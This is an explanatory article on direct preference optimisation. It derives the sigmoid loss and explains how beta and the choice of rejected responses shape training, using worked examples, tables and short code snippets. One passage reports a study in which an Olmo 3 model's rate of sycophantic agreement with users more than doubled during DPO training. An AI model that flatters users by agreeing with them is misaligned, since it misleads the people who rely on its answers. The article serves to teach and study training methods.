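# How beta and the choice of rejected responses shape direct preference optimisation with the sigmoid loss

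## Fine-tuning a language model on preferred and rejected responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning, which developers had until then used for the same purpose. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. Anyone who runs DPO has to set beta, a number that controls how far the preferences should move the model from that copy, and choose which responses to use as the rejected ones.

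### The probability of a whole response

A language model works with tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps, in the notation that Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) use in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

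Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens, and π is the model, treated as a probability distribution over responses. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.8, which is fairly confident, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. For a 400-token answer of the same kind, it is about 2 × 10⁻³⁹. These values are tiny because the probability is spread over an enormous number of possible replies, not because anything is wrong with either answer.

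Practitioners therefore take natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The 200-token answer has a log-probability of 200 × ln 0.8, or −44.6 nats (the nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), and the longer one has −89.3. Each token adds a negative term, so long responses tend to score lower than short ones whatever their quality, and a single log-probability is hard to interpret. Comparing two models on the same response is more informative. If a second model gives the 200-token answer −47.6, the difference is 3 nats, and the first model is about 20 times as likely to write it (e³ ≈ 20). DPO uses a difference of this kind called the log-ratio, which is the log-probability of a response under the policy minus its log-probability under a fixed reference model.

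### From demonstrations to preference pairs

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to answer prompts. The developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of each response token, leaving the prompt out of the loss.

SFT needs a response worth copying and cannot mark a response as bad. This makes it poorly suited to some tasks, such as open-ended writing, which rarely has a single best answer according to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a family of small language models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a case where further SFT on text from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made the Olmo model worse. The same kind of text became useful once the developers paired each response with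 a poorer one.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, gives a short example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Real pairs run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a person or an automated system has to judge which response is better.

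Originally, the model wrote several responses to a prompt and human raters compared them. Human labels are expensive, and many recent projects do without them. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe a typical substitute in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, which covers two open Japanese models. They sampled four responses per prompt from the SFT model, had another language model score each for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and took the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best response scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. Together with a similar procedure for safety prompts, this left about 155,000 pairs for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger.

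The preferred responses in a dataset reflect the designer's filtering rules as well as the judge's verdicts. The LLM-jp-4 team discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy would not learn length in place of quality. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, with four samples and an AI judge, but its developers required the chosen response to contain the longer final answer.

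The Index SLM developers scored samples for writing tasks with a reward model, a network that outputs a single number for quality, and built the instruction-following pairs by hand. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, the developers took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size, without scoring either. They assumed that the larger model would usually do better.

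### Turning comparisons into a reward

A comparison says which of two responses won. To train on many of them, researchers usually assume that each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that a higher reward makes a win more likely but not certain. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives the assumption a precise form:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

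The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one response has reward 2 and the other has reward 1, the first is preferred with probability σ(1), about 0.73. A gap of 3 gives 0.95, and equal rewards give 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pairwise comparison may hide how strong the preference was, and that labels from an AI judge may carry over the judge's biases.

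Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that DPO set out to simplify, uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward model to the pairs. It then trains the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly, subject to a penalty. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the first term is the average reward of the responses the policy writes and π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which training began. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy itself writes:

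KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E over y from π of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

A toy case shows how beta weighs reward against divergence from the reference model. In this case, a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model writes each half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. A policy that writes the better one 90% of the time earns an average of 0.9, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. With beta at 0.1, the penalty is 0.037, so the objective rises from 0.5 to about 0.86. With beta at 2, the penalty is 0.74 and the objective falls to 0.16.

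The reward model is accurate only for some responses, because it learned from ones that resemble the SFT model's. Rafailov and colleagues explain that penalising movement away from the SFT model keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximise reward could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### What DPO replaced

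RLHF in this form is cumbersome because the developer must train a separate reward model, then repeatedly sample text from the policy, score it and update the policy. Proximal policy optimisation, the usual algorithm, also needs a network to estimate expected rewards. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best policy for the penalised objective determines the reward, up to a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. A developer can therefore fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. The method still uses SFT and a reference model.

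DPO resembles ordinary supervised training, and the model does not have to generate new text during it. For each pair, the loss uses four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. The loss falls as the chosen response's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert credits DPO mainly with making preference training cheap enough for many more people to try. Adoption took some months, while practitioners found suitable data and learned that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β was the first popular model to use it, in October 2023, and Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 followed.

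Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, date the standard open recipe to 2024. That recipe was SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem. From 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning became the main part of post-training, though many open recipes still include DPO as one stage among several.

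Olmo 3 shows what that stage can contribute, because its developers published scores after each stage of training. The table gives the scores for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, length-controlled win rate) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
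| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |

The second-to-last test uses an AI judge to compare answers and corrects for its bias towards long ones. DPO produced most of the gain in mathematics and programming, but it made instruction-following worse until reinforcement learning repaired it. Repeated evaluations of the same model typically varied by about 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.9 on IFEval, so measurement noise is unlikely to explain either change. The developers also found that reinforcement learning produced larger gains when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model.

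Other teams use different sequences of training stages. The LLM-jp-4 models went through SFT and DPO with no reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, describes applying DPO after reinforcement learning. Some teams skip DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, instead uses reinforcement learning against a reward model so that the reward acts on the policy's own fresh responses rather than on a fixed set of pairs.

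### What a practitioner sets

In the Hugging Face library, a complete DPO run needs only a few lines of Python:

```python
config = DPOConfig(loss_type=["sigmoid"], beta=0.1, learning_rate=1e-6)
trainer = DPOTrainer(model="my-sft-model", ref_model=None,
                     args=config, train_dataset=pairs)
trainer.train()
```

The loss type "sigmoid" selects the original DPO loss from more than a dozen alternatives. The loss type, beta and learning rate shown here are all defaults. If no reference model is given, the library uses the policy as it stood before training. Since the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and free the memory it would occupy. The variable "pairs" holds the prompts with their chosen and rejected responses.

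The defaults are close to common practice. The Index SLM developers used the same beta and learning rate for a single pass through their data, and Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide from an AI company that sells fine-tuning services, also recommends starting with a beta of 0.1. The learning rate is much lower than in SFT. For example, the LLM-jp-4 team cut the peak learning rate to less than a fortieth of its SFT value.

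However, a beta copied from another project can mislead if that project's loss treats response length differently. The standard sigmoid loss sums log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, while a variant divides each log-ratio by the response's length. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a run that used this variant on an earlier Olmo model, with a beta of 5. For 200-token responses, that is equivalent to a beta of 5/200, or 0.025, in the standard loss, which is a quarter of the usual 0.1.

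Even the Hugging Face manual can confuse readers about what beta does. One passage describes beta as controlling "the strength of the preference signal", which seems to imply that a higher beta moves the model further from the reference model, but another states that a higher beta means less deviation from it.

The dataset has no default, and it affects more than benchmark scores. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks how often a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agrees with the user over the course of its training. The rate more than doubled during the DPO stage. It was lower when the researchers trained only on pairs picked by an AI judge than when they trained only on pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model. How large should beta be, and which responses should be used as the rejected ones?

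## The DPO loss and what its sigmoid does

Beta and the rejected response both enter the DPO loss inside its sigmoid. The derivation of that loss shows how DPO can optimise the same objective as RLHF without a reward model, and which assumptions this requires.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective. Its reward and its KL penalty are both averages over responses that the policy writes, so they combine into one average:

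maximise E over y from π of [r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation and leaves the solution unchanged:

minimise E over y from π of [log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y) / β]

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the product π_ref × exp(r/β). The product is not a probability distribution, because its values over all possible responses do not sum to 1. Dividing by their sum, the partition function Z(x), fixes that:

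π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and beta, so the policy cannot change it. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. This assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, but a real network can represent only some distributions with its weights.

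The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. If one response's reward is higher than another's by beta, the ratio of their probabilities rises by a factor of e (about 2.7) compared with the reference model. In the earlier example, the prompt has two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, which the reference model produces equally often. At a beta of 2, the ratio rises by a factor of exp(0.5), or 1.65, and the best policy produces the better response 62% of the time. That policy scores 0.56 on the objective, against 0.5 for the unchanged reference model and 0.16 for a policy that produces the better response 90% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the best policy almost never produces the worse response.

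Researchers knew this solution before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ responses of 200 tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The rearrangement requires the reference model to give every response a probability above zero, since otherwise the ratio would be undefined. Standard language models meet this requirement because they assign some probability to every token.

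The Bradley-Terry model enters next, as an assumption about how preferences arise. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which drops out because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the two rewards. Writing y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one:

P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(β log (π*(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log (π*(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)))

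The right-hand side no longer contains a reward or an intractable sum. What remains is to put the policy in training in place of the unknown π*, and to adjust its weights until the recorded preferences are as probable as possible. Maximising a probability is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, which gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(m)

m = β × [log (π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − log (π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x))]

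The number m is the implicit margin. It is the difference between two implicit rewards, each of which is beta times the log-ratio of a response. In code, the loss takes two lines once the four log-probabilities are available:

```python
margin = beta * ((pi_chosen - ref_chosen) - (pi_rejected - ref_rejected))
loss = -torch.nn.functional.logsigmoid(margin).mean()
```

DPO can still learn any pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can express after dropping β log Z(x). Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that shifting any reward function in this way, prompt by prompt, can turn it into exactly one function of the form β log (π/π_ref).

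The final step also assumes that the pairs are a fair and sufficiently large sample of the preferences that the Bradley-Terry model describes, because maximum likelihood recovers the underlying rewards only from such a sample. Rafailov and colleagues outline a method in which the reference model writes both responses and people label them. For public datasets whose original SFT model was unavailable, they first fine-tuned a reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. Many current datasets are further from this ideal. The developers of the Olmo 3 reasoning models, for example, never compared the two responses in a pair. The loss can still improve a model trained on such pairs, as it did for Olmo 3, but the derivation no longer guarantees that the result is the best policy for anyone's preferences.

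Even with ideal data, the equivalence with RLHF holds only for the policy that fully minimises the loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, extend the equivalence to a family of losses but warn that it is not guaranteed when the loss is only partly minimised. Real training runs stop before reaching the minimum, so the resulting policy depends on the course of training as well as on where the minimum lies.

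### Three factors in each update

At each step, training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the reference model's log-probabilities are constants. The gradient for one pair is therefore

∇loss = −β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x)]

The difference in square brackets sets the direction of the update, which favours weight changes that make the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. Effects that are equal for both responses cancel. For example, if both open with the same 50 tokens, those tokens contribute nothing, because the policy gives them identical probabilities in each response.

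*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu et al., 2026) illustrates the cancellation with a program that should return the largest number in a list. The chosen answer is `max(xs)`. If the rejected answer is `min(xs)`, the update favours picking the maximum over the minimum. If the rejected answer is instead `max(0, max(xs))`, which wrongly returns 0 for a list of negative numbers, both programs pick the maximum. In the paper's simplified two-feature model, that shared feature cancels and the update only discourages the extra zero.

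The factor σ(−m) is the weight of the pair, and it equals the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the rejected response would win the comparison. The weight is close to 1 when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, and close to 0 when they put it in the right order by a wide margin. The original paper gives the correct gradient in its main text, but the last formula in the appendix's derivation reverses the sign inside the weight, which would concentrate training on the pairs that the policy already orders correctly. Lambert gives the derivation line by line with the correct sign.

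Beta multiplies the whole gradient and also appears in the weight, as part of m. *ξ-DPO* (2026) contains a short proof of both roles for a related loss, which uses length-normalised log-probabilities and no reference model. A higher beta strengthens updates on wrongly ordered pairs and makes those on correctly ordered pairs fade sooner.

The reference model does not appear in the square brackets, so it influences training only through the weight. If the weight were constant, the reference model would have no effect on training, and nothing in the loss would stop the policy from lowering the probability of a rejected response indefinitely.

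Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted method of this kind, unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. They print two of its attempts to summarise Reddit posts, each of which begins with a word or a few words connected to the post and then repeats "when" dozens of times. They blame this on lowering probabilities without constraint. They left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was generally meaningless, but kept it for the simpler task of continuing movie reviews. The two samples show that training without the weight can wreck a model, but not how often it does.

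### Where training starts

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every log-ratio is zero, so every pair has an implicit margin of 0, a loss of −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693, and a weight of 0.5. A pair whose rejected response is gibberish starts with the same weight as a pair whose rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one. Their first updates can still differ a great deal, but only through the difference between the chosen and rejected log-probability gradients.

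The starting value is also a useful check on a new training run. If the loss on the first batch is far from 0.693, the policy and the reference model assign different probabilities, perhaps because someone loaded the wrong checkpoint.

As training proceeds, the margins spread out. The table shows some possible cases at a beta of 0.1, with the log-ratios in nats.

| Log-ratio of chosen | Log-ratio of rejected | Implicit margin | Loss | Weight |
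|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −8 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| −5 | −15 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| −8 | +2 | −1.0 | 1.313 | 0.731 |

The loss and the weight are the same for log-ratios of +2 and −8 as for −5 and −15. In the first case, the chosen response has become about 7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected response about 3,000 times less likely, which is what most people would expect preference training to do. In the second case, both responses have become less likely, the chosen one by a factor of about 150 and the rejected one by a factor of about 3 million.

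The loss constrains only the difference between two log-ratios, so the probability of the chosen response can rise or fall while the loss decreases. When it falls, researchers call this likelihood displacement. Probabilities over all responses must sum to 1, so when both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses gain it. The pair contains no information about whether those other responses are good or bad.

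Lambert writes that DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, with the rejected one falling further. According to Hugging Face's manual, DPO typically works by suppressing rejected responses more than by promoting chosen ones. Cai and colleagues measured the effect on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained to write code. The chosen responses were GPT-4o solutions that passed all tests, and the rejected ones were failed solutions that the model itself had written before DPO. After training, the average log-ratio on a fixed set of 512 prompts was −6.8 for chosen responses and −16.3 for rejected ones, close to the −5 and −15 of the worked example. Only 5% of the prompts had a chosen response that held or gained probability and a rejected one that lost it.

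A log-ratio of −6.8 makes a response about 900 times less likely. This may be less serious than it sounds, because over a 200-token answer it lowers each token's probability by only about 3% on average. Cai and colleagues also repeated the training with rejected responses from several other models. How far the likelihood of chosen responses fell had almost no correlation (0.02) with the improvement on new coding problems, although there were too few runs to rule out a connection.

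Even when the margin is positive, the policy can give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −45. If training moves these to −58 and −53, the log-ratios are +2 and −8, and with β = 0.1 the margin is 1.0. The rejected response is still e⁵, or about 150, times as likely as the chosen one.

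During training, Hugging Face's library logs an "accuracy", the share of pairs whose chosen response has the higher implicit reward. This can reach 100% while the policy still gives many rejected responses a higher probability than the chosen ones. The library also logs the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, which show whether each has risen or fallen.

### Sigmoid and hinge losses

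The sigmoid is one way among several to turn a margin into a loss. Another is the hinge loss, which comes from support vector machines, an older type of classifier. SLiC-HF, a method that Lambert places slightly before DPO, applied it to language models. In the original version, which Liu and colleagues set out in their survey, the loss penalised a pair unless the log-probability of the chosen response exceeded that of the rejected one by a fixed amount. It also included an SFT term and had no reference model. Other researchers soon replaced the raw log-probabilities with log-ratios, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the result as a hinge variation of DPO. In the form that both Tang and colleagues and *Cal-DPO* (2024) use, it is

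hinge loss = max(0, 1 − m)

where m is the same implicit margin as in DPO. The loss falls in a straight line until the margin reaches 1 and is zero from there on. At a beta of 0.1, it reaches zero when the two log-ratios differ by 10 nats, which is why Hugging Face's manual describes beta in this loss as the reciprocal of the margin. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the corresponding weight is all or nothing, and the next table compares it with the sigmoid's.

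| Implicit margin | Difference in log-ratios at beta 0.1 | Sigmoid weight | Hinge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00005 | 0 |

Once a pair has passed the hinge's threshold, it has no further effect on training unless other updates push its margin back below 1. Under the sigmoid loss, the weight shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so every pair continues to push its two responses apart. (A third option, the squared loss of a method called IPO, pulls the margin back down if it overshoots a target.)

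The margin that minimises the sigmoid loss depends on the labels. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 of them prefer the first. If the dataset contains all 100 judgements, the average loss is lowest at a margin m of about 1, where σ(m) = 0.73. A larger margin would raise the loss on the 27 dissenting judgements by more than it lowered the loss on the other 73. But most preference datasets contain one judgement per pair, and with one judgement a larger margin always lowers the loss. A model with enough capacity to rank every training pair as labelled can therefore keep reducing its loss by increasing the margins, even on pairs where people would be nearly evenly divided.

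Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast such growth is for linear classifiers. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, no finite weights minimise the loss. Under gradient descent, the weights then grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the updates, because the others contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

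If the step size and the gradient difference stay constant, the number of steps a single preference pair needs to reach a margin m is proportional to eᵐ + m − 1. The margin never stops growing, but its growth soon becomes very slow. A pair that takes 100 steps to reach a margin of 1 needs about 800 to reach 3 and 5,600 to reach 5.

These figures are only a rough guide to what happens in a language model. Soudry and colleagues' main theorem covers linear models trained by plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, and they point out that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which is commonly used for language models, change the outcome. Pairs also affect one another, because training on one changes the weights used for all of them.

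A more important difference is that a classifier's predictions depend only on which side of the boundary an example falls on, so inflating every margin leaves them unchanged. Soudry and colleagues even suggest that long training can help a classifier, since it continues to improve the direction of the boundary after the training error has reached zero. In DPO, the size of the margin measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so inflating the margins changes what the model writes. A margin of 5 at a beta of 0.1 means that the odds between two responses have changed by a factor of e⁵⁰.

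How far the model drifts during a DPO run therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data as well as on beta. This is one reason to favour low learning rates and short runs. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in one of their dialogue runs and raised the possibility that the model was over-optimising its implicit reward.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the choice of loss matters. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts with several losses, including the sigmoid, hinge and squared ones, and ran each over a range of betas for 20,000 steps. An 11-billion-parameter preference model scored the summaries. As the policies moved away from their starting point, their summaries first improved and then got worse. The curves for the different losses had similar shapes and similar peaks at similar KL divergences. In a second test, a PaLM 2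 model compared summaries from the different losses and rated them about equal, provided that each loss had a suitable beta.

On this evidence, swapping the sigmoid for a hinge does not by itself protect a model from over-training. The hinge loss stops increasing the margin once it reaches a fixed value, but with a small beta the model must move far from the reference model to reach that value. Tang and colleagues concluded that the choice of beta appeared to matter more than the choice of loss. Their experiments covered only one task, though, and noisier labels or many more passes over the data might reveal a clearer difference between the losses.

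### The 2023 comparison with PPO

The original experiments compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and used the classifier to form six preference pairs per opening. They then trained with each method at several settings, 22 runs in all, and measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps.

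DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores while DPO had only the pairs. Since both methods pursue the same objective, the result suggests that DPO optimised it more efficiently in this setting. It does not show how the methods compare when no exact reward exists.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. They used each method to train the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on human preferences between summaries, and GPT-4 judged the results against the human-written summaries. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. Temperature controls how random the output is, and DPO's win rate fell much less than PPO's as it increased. The team did not seriously tune beta for DPO.

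In a direct comparison, human raters also favoured DPO, preferring its summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, based on 272 responses. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they did not. Rafailov and colleagues used the instructions that mentioned conciseness for their main results, because GPT-4 otherwise chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did.

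The same models then summarised news articles, which neither had encountered in preference training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries, against 26% for PPO. In dialogue, using the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, DPO beat the dataset's chosen responses. It also roughly matched sampling 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scores highest, which takes much more computation. That experiment had no working PPO model for comparison because the publicly available one did no better than the base model.

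These results date from 2023 and no longer represent the balance of evidence. Lambert reports that several later studies, some of which held the training data constant, found reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO. One proposed explanation is that DPO learns from responses from other models or earlier versions of the policy, whereas reinforcement learning scores responses from the current policy.

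## What beta controls

Rafailov and colleagues describe beta as the parameter that controls how far the policy deviates from the reference model. In the RLHF objective, beta does this directly, as the coefficient on the KL divergence. The DPO loss has no KL term, so beta acts only by multiplying the log-ratios inside the sigmoid. It affects where the ideal policy lies, how far apart the log-ratios of two responses must move before the pair has little effect on training, and how large the first gradient is. A low beta makes the first gradient smaller but puts the ideal policy further from the reference model, so different papers describe its effect in opposite terms.

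### The policy that minimises the loss

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the ideal policy from the data alone. Let p_c(y | x) be the probability that response y appears as the chosen response to prompt x, and p_r(y | x) the probability that it appears as the rejected one. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × (p_c(y | x) / p_r(y | x))^(1/β)

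where ∝ means "proportional to", since the values still have to be divided by their sum. A response gains probability if it appears more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, and the exponent 1/β sets how strongly.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, which the reference model writes equally often. The chosen response is A 60% of the time, and the rejected response comes from the reference model, so it is A half the time. The ratio p_c/p_r is then 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, or 1.5 times as large for A. At a beta of 1, the ideal policy's odds of A over B are 1.5 to 1, so it writes A 60% of the time, as often as A appears among the chosen responses. At a beta of 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the policy writes A 98% of the time. At a beta of 2, it writes A 55% of the time, less often than A appears among the chosen responses.

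Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, had already derived the same formula for a method that teaches a model from a single sentence of feedback. They note that when the rejected responses come from the reference model, a beta of 1 reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses, and a lower beta exaggerates how that distribution differs from the reference model's. At the usual setting of 0.1, the target of DPO training is therefore a model that differs from the rejected responses in the same ways as the chosen ones do, but much more strongly.

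The formula assumes that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently. This assumption fits the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs well, because a large model wrote one response and a small model wrote the other. It does not fit the LLM-jp-4 pairs, because the developers took the best and worst of the same four samples.

The assumption that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently matters even with two responses. Suppose that people compare A with B directly and 60% prefer A. A then makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones, so at a beta of 1 the formula gives odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour of A. Minimising the loss itself gives 1.5 to 1. The formula fails here because B is always the rejected response when A is the chosen one.

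Stephan and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that independent draws from two sources always satisfy Bradley-Terry, with log(p_c/p_r) as the reward. Pan and colleagues present their result as free of the Bradley-Terry assumption, but the independence assumption implies that assumption. The log-ratio reward also gives a meaning to pairs that nobody compared. For data like Olmo 3's, the reward that the standard loss would recover is how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given response.

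### When a pair loses its influence

For data that do not come from independent draws, the margin is a better guide. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, restate the general rule behind the earlier example of 100 judgements: the best margin for a pair is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer its first response. Beta then converts this number into a distance that the policy has to travel:

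difference in log-ratios = log-odds of the preference / β

The table gives this difference, the log-ratio gap, in nats.

| Preference to fit | Best margin | Gap at beta 1 | Gap at beta 0.1 | Gap at beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 41 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.4 | 14 | 139 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.9 | 29 | 294 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.6 | 46 | 460 |

When the fitted preference reaches 95%, the weight of a correctly labelled pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.05. Reaching 95% requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of 19 at a beta of 1, and by a factor of 19¹⁰, or about 6 trillion, at a beta of 0.1.

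Over long responses this is again a small change per token, about 7% if each response has 200 tokens and contributes half of the 29 nats. At a beta of 0.01, however, the two responses cannot contribute equally. The 200-token answer from the earlier example has a log-probability of −44.6, so it can gain at most 44.6 nats before its probability reaches 1. The other 249 nats have to come from making the rejected response less likely.

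A response's probability cannot rise above 1, but it can shrink towards zero by any factor. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) maps the loss for a pair to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4 (chosen) and 0.1 (rejected), and finds that the loss is lowest when the rejected response's probability is close to zero, regardless of the chosen one's. A lower beta requires a larger gap between the two responses' log-ratios to reach the same loss, and when beta is low enough, only a fall in the rejected response's probability can produce that gap.

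If the policy can be any distribution, beta has no effect on how well DPO fits the preferences, because the policy can offset a halved beta by doubling every gap, which leaves every margin unchanged. Beta also cannot help DPO fit preferences that no set of scores can represent. For example, if 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, then under Bradley-Terry, 69% must prefer A to C. Wills and colleagues show that when the true figure is different, some error remains however large the model is.

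### Beta and the learning rate

Beta also multiplies the gradient. At the start of training, the factor in front of the gradient difference is 0.5 when beta is 1, 0.05 when beta is 0.1 and 0.005 when beta is 0.01, so plain gradient descent starts more slowly with a low beta.

The next table shows the log-ratio gap, in nats, for a single pair under plain gradient descent. It assumes a constant gradient difference and a step size at which a factor of 1 would widen the gap by 1 nat per step.

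| Steps | Beta 1 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 46 | 44 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 92 | 457 |

The policy with the lowest beta has hardly moved after 100 steps, but after a million it has moved much further than the others, because its preference pair keeps influencing the updates for longest.

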